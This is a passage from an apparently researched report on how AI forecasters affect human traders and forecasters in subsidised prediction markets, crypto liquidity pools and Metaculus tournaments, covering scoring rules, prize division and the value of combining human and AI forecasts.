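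The sponsor's loss is limited. If the event happens, the sponsor owes *q*_Y dollars and has collected *C* − *b* ln 2, where *b* ln 2 is the starting value of *C*. *C* is always larger than *q*_Y, so the loss is less than *b* ln 2, or $69.31 in the example. With *n* possible outcomes that start at equal prices, the limit is *b* ln *n*.

The limit is the same however many people trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, treats each trade as a new forecast, which earns its own accuracy score minus the score of the forecast before it. A trader who moves the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ therefore gains

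$$b\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} \;\text{ if the event happens, and }\; b\,\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \;\text{ if it does not.}$$

When these gains are added up over all traders, everything cancels except the opening and closing prices.

In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared Hanson's formula with an order book in a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The formula market was more accurate, especially on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened. The data came from a US intelligence forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015, so the result concerns human traders.

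### Who gets the sponsor's money?

Suppose *b* is $100, the price opens at 50 cents and the true chance of the event is 80%. An AI forecaster that moves the price to 80 cents gains $47.00 if the event happens and loses $91.63 if it does not. Its expected profit is 0.8 × $47.00 − 0.2 × $91.63, or about $19.30, and the sponsor pays all of it.

Now add a person who thinks the chance is 60%. The table shows average results for different orders of trading.

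| What happens | Person | AI forecaster | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person trades, and moves the price to 60 cents | +$10.1 | – | −$10.1 |
| The person moves the price to 60 cents, then the AI forecaster moves it to 80 | +$10.1 | +$9.2 | −$19.3 |
| The AI forecaster moves the price to 80 cents, and the person does not trade | $0 | +$19.3 | −$19.3 |
| The AI forecaster moves the price to 80 cents, then the person pushes it back to 60 | −$9.2 | +$19.3 | −$10.1 |

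If the person trades first, the AI forecaster costs them nothing, and the sponsor pays an extra $9.20 for a better forecast. If the AI forecaster trades first, the person misses out on a $10.10 reward that they would have earned in the same market without it. A person who doesn't notice that the new price contains better information does worse still and pays almost half of the AI forecaster's profit.

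Uninformed traders who place small orders pay almost nothing because, as Hanson notes, the formula has no spread on very small trades. If the price is 80 cents and the true chance is 80%, someone who buys one Yes contract loses less than a tenth of a cent on average. Someone who buys 35 contracts raises the price to 85 cents and loses 90 cents on average, or 2.6 cents per contract. For an order of a given size, the loss depends only on *b* and the price, not on how many AI forecasters are trading. In the earlier order-book example, makers charged everyone 4 cents because 20% of takers were AI forecasters.

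Informed trading therefore comes closest to leaving uninformed people no worse off when a sponsor funds the market maker. The sponsor pays for the information, and uninformed people who split evenly between Yes and No break even as a group, apart from the small cost of moving the price. Informed people who are slower than the AI forecaster still lose their reward, and mistaken people still lose money.

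### When ordinary depositors are the market maker

On some blockchain exchanges, ordinary users fund the market maker. On Uniswap, the largest of these exchanges, anyone can deposit a pair of assets in a pool, and the depositors share the trading fees. The basic pricing formula keeps the product of the two amounts in the pool constant.

Suppose a pool holds $200,000 and 100 units of the cryptocurrency ether, so its price is $2,000 per ether. The price elsewhere then jumps to $2,200. Traders called arbitrageurs buy 4.65 ether from the pool for $9,762, which raises the pool's price to $2,200. They sell the ether elsewhere for $10,238 and make $476. The depositors have $476 less than they would if the pool had sold the same ether at $2,200.

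Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, named this gap "loss-versus-rebalancing". They compared the pool with a portfolio that makes the same trades at outside market prices, which separates the loss from rises and falls in the price of ether. In their model, the loss equals the arbitrageurs' profit. For a constant-product pool, it is σ²/8 of the pool's value per day, where σ is the daily volatility of the price. If σ is 5%, the pool loses about 0.03% a day, or $312.50 on a $1 million pool.

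Arbitrageurs do not need a forecast, only the current price on another exchange. They resemble the firms that raced for outdated offers in London, but a pool is worse off than a London market maker because it never cancels an offer.

Depositors still come out ahead if fees exceed the loss. Milionis and colleagues found that fees exceeded the loss by about 8% of the pool's value a year in Uniswap's older pool for ether and dollars between August 2021 and July 2022. Fritsch and Canidio (2024) simulated deposits in many pools over 2022 and 2023 in *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity*, assuming that arbitrageurs always corrected the pool's price when that was profitable.

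| Pools | Fees compared with losses to arbitrageurs | Who paid for the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Most-traded older pools (version 2), in 2023 | About three times as large | Traders, through fees |
| Less-traded newer pools (version 3) | Usually enough, sometimes 50% more | Traders, through fees |
| Main newer pool for ether and dollars | About 80% | Traders paid most, depositors the rest |

Fees fell short in most of the largest newer pools. Fritsch and Canidio suggest that competition between depositors may explain the difference. In the newer pools, depositors can choose the range of prices at which their money is available, and those who adjust their range often may take fees from those who don't. *Risks and Returns of Uniswap V3 Liquidity Providers* (2022) found that returns varied greatly and advised small investors who can't afford large losses to use simple strategies with low returns.

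The arbitrageurs compete to trade first after a price change, and Fritsch and Canidio note that most of the profit goes to validators, who decide the order of transactions on the blockchain. AI forecasters that race each other could similarly pay much of their profit to whoever sells them speed.

Refunding depositors' losses may not make them richer. In the model in *The Cost of Permissionless Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers* (2024), a refund does not raise the profits of competing depositors, probably because higher returns attract new deposits until the advantage disappears.

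Event contracts are much riskier for depositors than ether, because one of the pool's two contracts ends up worthless. Suppose a constant-product pool starts with 100 Yes and 100 No contracts, worth $100 together. Traders buy whichever side is becoming more likely, so the pool is left with more of the other. When Yes trades at price *p*, the pool is worth $200 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

| Price of Yes | Value of the pool, before fees |
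|---|---|
| 50 cents | $100.00 |
| 80 cents | $80.00 |
| 90 cents | $60.00 |
| 99 cents | $19.90 |

*pm-AMM*, a proposal from Paradigm, a venture capital firm that invests in these exchanges, warns that depositors are essentially guaranteed to lose everything by the time the market expires. A depositor in such a pool is in effect a sponsor, perhaps without realizing it. If the true chance is 80%, an AI forecaster that moves the price from 50 to 80 cents expects to make $20, and the depositors pay it unless fees cover it.

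The market maker's formula can also control when the sponsor loses money. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, 2026) shows how to adjust the amount of liquidity over time so that expected losses follow a schedule chosen in advance. A sponsor could use this to save some of the subsidy for later in the market. That would help people whose information arrives late, but not people who reach the same estimate as an AI forecaster a few hours after it does.

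### Bots on Manifold

Manifold is a forecasting site where people trade with a play currency called mana. Users create most of the markets, and the creator acts as the sponsor by supplying the mana for an automated market maker, which uses a version of the constant-product formula.

Manifold's documentation permits automated trading, and its account records can mark an account as a bot. In 2024, Manifold charged 0.25 mana for every order placed by a marked bot or through its programming interface. This fee was small, a quarter of a cent when 100 mana cost $1. By early 2026, its fee list included only a fee for comments. A site that labels bots can charge them more than people, which makers in an order book cannot do.

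People care about losing mana, even though it is not the same as losing money. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) explain in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that users could not turn mana back into dollars but could donate it to charity at the purchase rate, and had raised $316,000 this way by May 2024. When Manifold announced that it would cut the donation rate to a tenth, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold within a week. An AI forecaster that wins mana from a person can therefore reduce the amount that person can donate, as well as lower their ranking.

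Rasooly and Rozzi report that bots do a large share of the trading and try to exploit mistakes in prices. Their experiment suggests that the bots missed many of these mistakes. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi chose 817 markets and randomly raised the price in each by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. The reversal was more complete in markets with more traders, and where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question.

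Small rewards probably explain much of this. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets where moving the price by 5 points would cost more than 200 mana, or $2. In a market at that limit with a price near 50%, a trader who knew the price was 5 points off would expect to earn only about 10 mana, or 10 cents, by correcting it. Few people would do much research for 10 cents, and it wouldn't cover an AI forecaster that costs $8 to run.

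The experiment tracked prices but not individual accounts, so it cannot show how much mana the bots won or whether people would have won it without them. It also took place before AI forecasters came close to matching the best human forecasters. A follow-up experiment in markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

### Can a small subsidy buy a good forecast?

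If an AI forecaster can research a question for a few dollars, a sponsor should need only a small subsidy to attract it. Suppose a market opens at 50%, and research will show that the true chance is either 80% or 20%. The forecaster expects to earn 0.193 × *b*, so $8 of research is worth doing if *b* is at least $42. With *b* at $42, the sponsor can lose at most $29. The table compares this with a person whose research costs $200 (four hours at $50 an hour).

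| What research will show | Sponsor's maximum loss if research costs $8 | Sponsor's maximum loss if research costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | $29 | $719 |
| 60% or 40% | $275 | $6,885 |
| 55% or 45% | $1,107 | $27,679 |

With cheap research, sponsors could afford markets on thousands of questions too obscure for people to research. The sponsor's average cost is also much lower than the maximum. It is $8 in each row of the first column if the market closes as soon as the forecaster has traded.

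The table also shows that small improvements in accuracy need a large subsidy, which is a weakness of the idea. A sponsor who already has a good estimate has to risk over $1,000 to get someone to spend $8 on checking whether that estimate is 5 points off.

Most of the sponsor's money can also go to the fastest trader instead of to forecasters. In the example with *b* at $100, the AI forecaster earns about $19 by moving the price to 80 cents. If the market stays open until the result is known, the first bot to read the news moves the price almost to $1 or to zero and collects about $50 on average. The sponsor then spends 72% of its total loss on information that a news report would have provided for free. It can avoid this by closing the market before the result comes out, if the date is known.

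AI forecasters may also duplicate each other's work. Suppose several have the same estimate and an equal chance of trading first. If the first trade earns $19.30, two forecasters can each expect about $9.60, which covers research costing $8. A third would lower the average to about $6.40, so only two do the research, and the sponsor's $19.30 pays for the same work twice.

The most serious objection concerns people who know something that an AI forecaster cannot find online. Suppose public evidence points to 80%, but a local reporter has talked to the people involved and knows that the chance is 95%. Without the AI forecaster, she would expect to make $49.50 by moving the price from 50 to 95 cents. If the AI forecaster moves it to 80 cents first, she can expect only $9.40. The other $40.10 goes to the AI forecaster, for information the sponsor could have bought for $8. If talking to those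 people would cost her more than $9.40, she may not do it, and the price would stay at 80 cents.

A sponsor can reduce this problem by asking an AI forecaster first and opening the market at its estimate. Hanson advises sponsors to open at their own best estimate because it lowers the expected cost. If the market opens at 80 cents and *b* is about $527, the reporter again expects to make $49.50, and the sponsor pays only for what she adds. The sponsor's maximum loss is larger, though, at about $850 if the event does not happen.

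Someone also has to want the forecast enough to pay for it. Anyone can read a public price for free, so most people who would benefit have little reason to contribute. If an exchange funds the subsidy from its trading fees, takers pay for it, as they largely do for Kalshi's rebates to makers.

A sponsor may not need a market. Atanasov and colleagues found that prediction markets were about as accurate as polls that asked people for probabilities, scored them and combined their answers. In both systems, small groups of forecasters with the best records did better than larger groups. A sponsor who only wants the benefit of public information could pay ten AI forecasters $8 each and take the median of their forecasts. Markets are most useful when the sponsor doesn't know who has relevant knowledge, though an open tournament with a prize pool can attract those people too.

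## What do human forecasters lose when bots enter a scored tournament?

Besides the FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus runs open tournaments for the public. Participants enter probabilities, Metaculus scores them once it knows the result, and the most accurate share a prize. Some accounts belong to AI forecasters, which Metaculus calls bots. Nobody trades, so there is no spread or market maker, and bots can't win a person's stake. They can still take points, rank and sometimes prize money from people.

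### How one forecaster takes another's points

Metaculus starts from the log score, ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of all the others on the same question, multiplied by 100. With *n* forecasters, it is

$$\text{peer}_i = 100\left(\ln p_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\ln p_j\right)$$

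Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, because each comparison between two forecasters adds to one's score the same amount it subtracts from the other's.

Suppose Fay forecasts a 70% chance of rain, Gus forecasts 60%, and it rains. The table shows their scores with and without an AI that forecasts 90%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Peer score without the AI forecaster | Peer score with it |
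|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 70% | +15.4 | −4.9 |
| Gus | 60% | −15.4 | −28.0 |
| AI forecaster | 90% | – | +32.8 |

Neither person's forecast changed, so neither became less accurate. Fay's log score is −0.36 in both cases. But she now trails the average of her rivals instead of beating it, and the two people together have lost the 32.8 points that the AI forecaster gained. William Wang's law of conservation therefore applies to points as well as to securities.

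When a newcomer joins *n* people and scores *S*, each person's score changes as follows:

$$\text{new score} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\right)\times \text{old score} - \frac{S}{n}$$

The newcomer takes the same number of points from everyone, 16.4 each in the example. The first term also shrinks the old scores, but this hardly matters once there are more than a few people. A single AI forecaster therefore takes very few points from each person in a large field. If it scored 32.8 against 200 people instead of two, each would lose about 0.16 points.

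An AI forecaster can also lose points to people. If the day in the example had stayed dry, the AI forecaster would have scored −124.2, and both people would have scored much higher than without it. Fay's score would have risen from −28.8 to +40.5. The effect on her average score depends on whether the AI forecaster is right to be so confident. Its arrival lowers her average from +11.0 to −0.3 if the true chance of rain was 90%, but raises it from about zero to +11.0 if the true chance was 65%. Weak AI forecasters lose points to people here, just as they lose money to people on Kalshi.

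Metaculus gives zero points to anyone who hasn't forecast, so a forecaster can always score zero by skipping a question. If the true chance is 90%, Fay would do slightly better by skipping the question once the AI forecaster has joined, even though her forecast is better than Gus's.

### From points to prize money

Metaculus ranks forecasters in a tournament by adding up their peer scores, with some questions weighted more than others. It divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing.

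Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, written for Metaculus, gives the example of a tournament with five forecasters and $1,000 in prizes. Three of them score 1,200, 600 and 300 points and win $762, $190 and $48, while the two with negative totals win nothing. Metaculus pays no prizes under $50 in tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, so the $48 would now go to the top two.

Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open and counts the time before a forecaster's first forecast as zero. This gives AI forecasters an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because a program can forecast every question within minutes of its opening. One forecaster who joined halfway through scored 600 points and won a quarter as much money as an equally accurate forecaster who scored 1,200. Sylvain calculates in *New Tournament Scoring* that someone who joins 10% of the way through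 gets 81% of the prize they would otherwise have won.

A tournament can remove this advantage by scoring only the forecast standing at one chosen time. Metaculus did this when it launched its contests for AI forecasters, counting only the forecast at the close of each question, according to its *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*.

Most of the prize money goes to a few top finishers. Sylvain applied the squared rule to past tournaments and found that the best forecaster would have taken an average of 21% of the pool and the top ten 73%. The amounts are modest but not trivial for the winners. In a student contest that RAND, a US research institute, ran with Metaculus, the five most accurate students won between $615 and $927.

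AI forecasters can change people's shares of a prize even if they can't win it themselves. Suppose two people in a field of 50 have totals of 600 and 300 points and split $1,000 in proportion to the squares of their totals, so they get $800 and $200. Ten AI forecasters then join and all make the same forecasts, and any one of them would have scored 600 points if it had entered alone. Together they lower each person's total by about 100 points, so the two totals fall to about 500 and 200, and the prizes become about $860 and $140. People whose totals were just above zero drop below it and win nothing.

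Bots affect people's scores only if Metaculus includes bots' predictions in the average it compares people with. Metaculus describes the peer score as a comparison with all other predictions on a question and mentions no exception for bots, but it doesn't explicitly address events in which bots cannot win.

### Which prizes can AI forecasters win?

Metaculus's general competition rules bar bots from winning prizes unless a particular competition allows it, so what human forecasters lose varies from one competition to the next.

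| Event | Who takes part | Prize pool | Can AI forecasters win prizes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal bot tournament, three a year | AI forecasters, with professionals as a benchmark | $50,000 | Yes |
| MiniBench, every two weeks | AI forecasters | $1,000 | Yes |
| Metaculus Cup, three a year | People and AI forecasters | $5,000 | No |
| Market Pulse | People and AI forecasters | $7,500 | Yes |

Metaculus describes the Cup as its most popular tournament for people and invites bot makers to enter it as a test, without prizes. Bots remain eligible in Market Pulse, whose questions cover financial markets.

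Bot tournaments have separate prize pools, so an AI forecaster that wins one takes money that would otherwise go to other bot makers. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts these prizes at $175,000 a year, more than ten times the three Cups' combined pools. According to Metaculus, it ran 62 of the 173 AI forecasters in the spring 2026 tournament, and the makers of the other 111 competed for its $50,000 in prizes. The rules in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allow each maker one prize-eligible bot and forbid any human involvement in its forecasts.

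Human forecasters lose nothing to a separate prize pool for bots unless its sponsors would otherwise have paid for contests between people, and there is no public evidence on whether they would have. But on Metaculus, a person who is good at building an AI forecaster can now compete for much more prize money than one who is good at forecasting the questions in the Cup.

Some events let people enter a bot account as well as their own, including Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which had a $10,000 pool. Metaculus ranked everyone by the forecasts that stood on 17 January, so a bot gained nothing by answering on the first day or updating every hour after the deadline.

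Even when bots can't win a prize, people can use AI to compete for it. Metaculus lets people use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding. This is hard to check, since a person who copies an AI forecaster's answer and one who agrees with it after reading its research submit the same number. Someone who buys an $8 forecast from FutureSearch for each of about fifty Cup questions would spend about $400. Only a high finish would repay that, but it could reduce the winnings of someone who worked without AI.

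### The 2026 Cups

Astral Codex Ten reports that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup, ahead of Preseen's AI forecaster. In the summer Cup, de Neufville counted AI forecasters in five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. The tournament was still running, so the order may have changed.

The table shows the top five that day. The last two columns divide an imaginary $1,000 among only these five by the squared rule.

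| Account | Points | Prize if AI forecasters could win | Prize if only people could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| laertes (AI) | 661 | $248 | – |
| benshindel | 621 | $219 | $527 |
| Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 588 | $196 | $473 |
| cassi (AI) | 557 | $176 | – |
| manticAI (AI) | 533 | $161 | – |

If AI forecasters could win Cup prizes, these two people would get $415 between them instead of $1,000. Because the Cup excludes bots from prizes, the second-placed person lost first place to laertes but no prize money.

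Luck has a large effect on rankings this close. Astral Codex Ten checked the summer standings partway through and found that only two of the people and two of the AI forecasters from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Preseen's AI forecaster had dropped to 40th.

Human forecasters lose prize money directly in Market Pulse. Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's AI forecaster finished first in one edition. A winner with the average top share of 21% would take $1,575 from a $7,500 pool. Without that entrant, the money would go to the remaining forecasters with positive totals. Some of them are also AIs, so people wouldn't get all of it.

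The loss is easier to measure in tournaments than in markets because Metaculus records the exact time of every forecast. Metaculus could remove the AI forecasters from a finished Market Pulse tournament, recompute the scores and report what each person would have won. The result would be accurate as long as the AI forecasters had not led people to change their forecasts or give up on some questions.

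### What happens to accuracy?

The Community Prediction on each Metaculus question is a median of people's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. By default, Metaculus excludes bots from this and every other combined forecast, and it marks exceptions "Include Bots" in the sidebar. One exception was Metaculus' *[PRACTICE] What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), a practice question about how the best bot would do in the summer 2025 Cup.

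AI forecasters in the Cup therefore don't usually make the public forecast better or worse, but people also can't learn from them through it. In a market, an AI forecaster that forecasts a 90% chance of rain pushes up the price, and Fay can see the price rise and reconsider. On Metaculus she loses points to the AI forecaster, but the Community Prediction doesn't include its estimate. If it did, the median in the example would rise from 65% to 70%.

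For the fall 2026 Cup, Metaculus (2026) offers its usual $5,000, plus a $2,500 bonus if the Community Prediction beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. If Metaculus counted a good AI forecaster's predictions, the community would be more likely to win the bonus, and nobody in the community would lose as a result.

AI forecasters might also make some people's forecasts worse by making first place harder to reach. Nuño Sempere and a co-author point out that trying to finish among the top few differs from trying to be accurate, especially when there are fewer questions. Suppose one question remains, a person is 40 points behind an AI forecaster, and both think the event is 80% likely. If the person says 80%, the gap stays at 40 points. If the person says 70% and the event does not happen, they gain about 40.5 points on the AI forecaster and win. Saying 70% gives them a 20% chance of first place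 instead of none, but lowers their score by 2.6 points on average.

A human leader would create the same temptation. Metaculus reduces it by paying for total points instead of places, and considers this rule close to rewarding honest forecasts when a tournament has many independent questions. The temptation is stronger for someone who wants the title or a medal. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, medals depend on rank, and only the top 1% earn gold.

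### Rules that leave people no worse off

Metaculus also calculates a baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance instead of with other people's forecasts. On a yes-or-no question it is

$$100\,(1 + \log_2 p)$$

so a forecast of 50% scores zero and a perfect one scores 100. Fay's 70% earns +48.5 when it rains, whoever else is forecasting. With this score, the claim that better-informed participants leave others no worse off is true by definition, at least for points.

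That doesn't hold for a shared prize. The table shows Fay's result on the rainy day before and after the AI forecaster joins, assuming a $100 pool that depends only on this question and follows the squared rule with no minimum prize.

| Rule | Fay's score | Fay's prize |
|---|---|---|
| Peer score, AI forecaster in the average and eligible for the prize | +15.4 → −4.9 | $100 → $0 |
| Peer score, AI forecaster left out of both | +15.4 → +15.4 | $100 → $100 |
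| Baseline score, one shared pool | +48.5 → +48.5 | $77 → $23 |
| Baseline score, separate pools | +48.5 → +48.5 | $77 → $77 |

An absolute score keeps bots from affecting a person's points, but only a separate pool, or a sponsor who adds money for each new entrant, protects the person's prize money. A tournament can keep people's results separate from the bots' because forecasting doesn't require an opponent, but a market can't while people and bots trade in the same order book.

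Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, reports human and AI forecasts separately. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers compare probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and the AI forecasters of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, and read the AI forecasters' reasoning. Unlike the Cup, this arrangement lets people see the AI forecasts, and adding them doesn't change the experts' forecasts.

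Metaculus had a good reason to avoid absolute scores for prizes, though. Sylvain gives the example of adding five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone with 1,200 baseline points would gain 500 by giving the obvious answers, and the square of their total would double. Their peer total would not change, because everyone would give the same answers. Absolute scores would therefore protect people from stronger rivals, but they would also pay people, and any AI forecaster that answered every question, for forecasts that nobody needed.

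## Why would people keep contributing to a platform that AI forecasters have joined?

AI forecasters can take people's money, points or prizes, and can also remove their reason to research a question. This could harm a hybrid platform (a market or forecasting site with both human and AI forecasters) if the people who leave have information that the AI forecasters lack.

### Research has to pay for itself

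*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why prices can never contain everything that traders could find out. In its model, an asset's value has one part that a trader can learn by paying a research cost *c* and another that nobody can learn in advance. Traders who do no research still learn something from the price, because researchers' buying and selling moves it. If the price revealed everything that research could uncover, nobody would pay for research, and the price would no longer contain that information.

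The market settles in between, where the price hides just enough for researchers' trading gains to cover their costs. The hidden share of the learnable information is

$$\frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}$$

Here *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. Suppose the two variances are equal, and traders would pay $5 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses them $100. If research costs $200, about 49% of the learnable information is missing from the price. If AI forecasters do the same research for $8, 1.6% is missing.

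The reward for research falls along with its cost. A researcher's trading gain is worth $200 in the first case and $8 in the second, so a person who still spends $200 to learn the same facts loses $192. That person was only breaking even before, so they lose nothing by quitting. The losers are people who could do the research more cheaply than their rivals. A retired diplomat who needed only $40 worth of time used to come out $160 ahead and would now lose $32 by continuing.

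Cheap research can also leave a market with very little trading. People in this model trade because they have different beliefs, and if nearly everyone has done the same research, they agree. An exchange full of similar AI forecasters could therefore have accurate prices but few trades, unless people who bet for fun trade there too.

### Information that nobody has published

AI forecasters reduce the effort of using public information, but they can't easily replace a person who has visited a supplier or talked to a judge's former clerk. The local reporter in the subsidised-market example could still expect to make $9.40 after an AI forecaster had traded first. That was the value of what she alone knew, and a better AI forecaster can't take it without finding the same information elsewhere.

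Even so, better AI can make traders act less on private information. Suppose public evidence predicts a company's sales with a typical error of 20%, and a supplier's tip has a typical error of 10%. A forecaster who combines them correctly gives the tip 80% of the weight. If an AI model cuts the typical error of the public evidence to 10%, the tip gets only 50% of the weight.

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models how this affects prices. Lower uncertainty makes traders willing to bet more, which partly offsets the smaller weight they give to private clues. Shimao proves that under certain conditions, traders still respond less to those clues overall. In a numerical example, prices conveyed newly discovered information about 16% less precisely after some traders had adopted stronger AI and everyone had retrained their models. In a separate calculation, prices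 became 36% more informative to an observer who could do only simple analysis of public data, but 13% less informative to one who could already do advanced analysis.

The model describes trading in an asset like a share, and the evidence from actual language models is limited. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings in 50 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol moved its forecast about 6% less than GPT-5.2 did.

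Private information also includes inside information. If AI forecasters remove the reward for careful reading but not for secrets, honest amateurs will have less reason to trade, while people like the students who heard about Jeff Bezos's Super Bowl plans will have as much as before. The students' trading did little for anyone who wanted a forecast, since the answer would be public within days. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's (1971) argument that trading early on facts that will come out anyway can be profitable for the trader but of little value to society.

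### Would it matter if people left?

Losing an average forecaster would make little difference to accuracy. In the study by Atanasov and colleagues, the most accurate groups contained only the top 2% of forecasters from each season, and they beat groups three times as large.

Markets show a similar pattern. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 study of markets that used Hanson's formula. In that study, a small minority of informed traders earned the profits, and markets with such traders forecast better than markets without them.

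A platform can't keep only its best forecasters, because it first has to find them. Atanasov and colleagues note that identifying elite forecasters took thousands of people, hundreds of questions and several years. If AI forecasters discourage beginners, a platform may not notice for some time, since its current experts will still be there. An exchange also needs uninformed traders, because their losses pay for informed traders' research.

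Even when people with private information stay, market prices do not reflect all of it. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites an analysis by Page and Siemroth (2021) of 664 laboratory markets, in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of traders' private information.

### Do people improve a strong AI forecast?

In the late 2010s, before language models could forecast, a research agency of the US intelligence community called IARPA ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition for systems that combined people's judgments with statistical models. The developers of one of these systems, SAGE, reported in 2023 that the combination was more accurate than people working without the machine forecasts.

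Language models caught up with ordinary crowds soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues report that Schoenegger and co-authors (2024) found the combined forecast of 12 language models statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from that of 925 people in a three-month tournament. The average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

This works because people and machines make different mistakes. Let *p*_A be the AI's forecast, *p*_H the human crowd's forecast, and *z* the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The squared error of their average is

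$$\left(\frac{p_A+p_H}{2}-z\right)^2=\frac{(p_A-z)^2+(p_H-z)^2}{2}-\frac{(p_A-p_H)^2}{4}$$

Suppose the AI forecasts an 80% chance of rain, the crowd forecasts 60%, and it rains. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. Subtracting 0.01 for their disagreement gives 0.09, the squared error of the averaged forecast, 70%. The averaged forecast does worse than the AI here, but over many questions it beats the AI if the crowd's mean squared error is only slightly larger than the AI's. When the two disagree by 20 points on each question, the crowd's error can be up to 0.02 larger.

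*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested this by finding the mix of market price and AI forecast that best predicted the outcomes. The scores are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Questions | AI alone | Market price alone | Best mix | Weight on the market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 14% |
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 67% |

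Adding the market price to the AI's forecasts helped on heavily traded questions but not on the ForecastBench ones. In another test on the ForecastBench questions, the AI scored 0.075 when it could see the price and 0.085 when it could not. It had probably already used the price, which would explain why adding it again didn't help.

Weak models can help a good crowd in the same way. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four models that could not search for news on 4,974 questions. The best model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical models. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones still reduced error by 3.35% compared with the existing forecasts alone. The models helped most in markets and crowds with few participants.

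Disagreement also matters when every forecaster is a machine. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the best team of five forecasts drawn from five models. Removing Grok 4 hurt the team most, although it ranked third in accuracy on its own, because its forecasts differed from the rest. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference. Aitchison and colleagues work for Mantic, which builds AI forecasters, and they tested only 113 questions. But the result suggests that a competent person with a different way of thinking would help a platform with many similar AI forecasters more than another AI forecaster would.

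Other tests are less favourable to people. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a venture-forecasting tournament, adding the best human's judgments to those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the forecasts less accurate. When a crowd is much less accurate than the AI, its errors outweigh the benefit of its different judgments.

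In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), people and bots also traded in the same markets, on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. These mixed markets generally matched or beat markets of bots alone, but not in marketing or education. With only five findings per field, one surprising result could change the ranking. The bots were also simple programs trained on 402 earlier replications, not modern AI forecasters.

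The best available test would combine the ten Metaculus Pros with the best AI forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, the two teams were almost equally accurate, but Metaculus reports that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions and the AI team won by larger margins on many of the others. The teams must often have disagreed, so the average of their forecasts would probably have beaten both. Metaculus scored the teams against each other but did not report a combined forecast.

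### When everyone copies the same number

Combining forecasts helps only if the forecasters bring different information. Suppose nine of ten accounts copy a market price of 60%, and the tenth does research and forecasts 90%. The average is 63% and the median is 60%, so the combined forecast stays close to the market price and reflects little or none of the new research.

AI forecasters do copy existing forecasts. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI forecaster matched the market but did not beat it. The AI's explanation for its April 2026 forecast was that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Tiwari and colleagues found that when they showed a model the existing forecast before asking for its own, the improvement from combining the two fell by about half.

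People who use AI can create the same problem. Metaculus (2026) cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. But Chakravorti and colleagues note that AI advice can improve each person's answer while making the crowd's combined answer worse, because it makes everyone's answers more alike. If everyone on a platform uses the same assistant, their forecasts may be accurate but together add little information to the assistant's own.

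Hiding forecasts until people and bots have answered prevents some copying, which is why Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. An exchange can't do this, because traders need to see the price. In tournaments, copying may also lower a forecaster's score. Metaculus tuned one bot's instructions to match the Community Prediction, and in the fall 2025 contest that bot averaged 2.76 points per question, while the version it was based on averaged 4.71.

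### Who takes part, and why?

No published study appears to have measured whether people leave a forecasting platform when bots arrive. The Metaculus Cup offers weak evidence, because bots entered all three Cups below.

| Metaculus Cup | Forecasters ranked | Forecasters who answered more than 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
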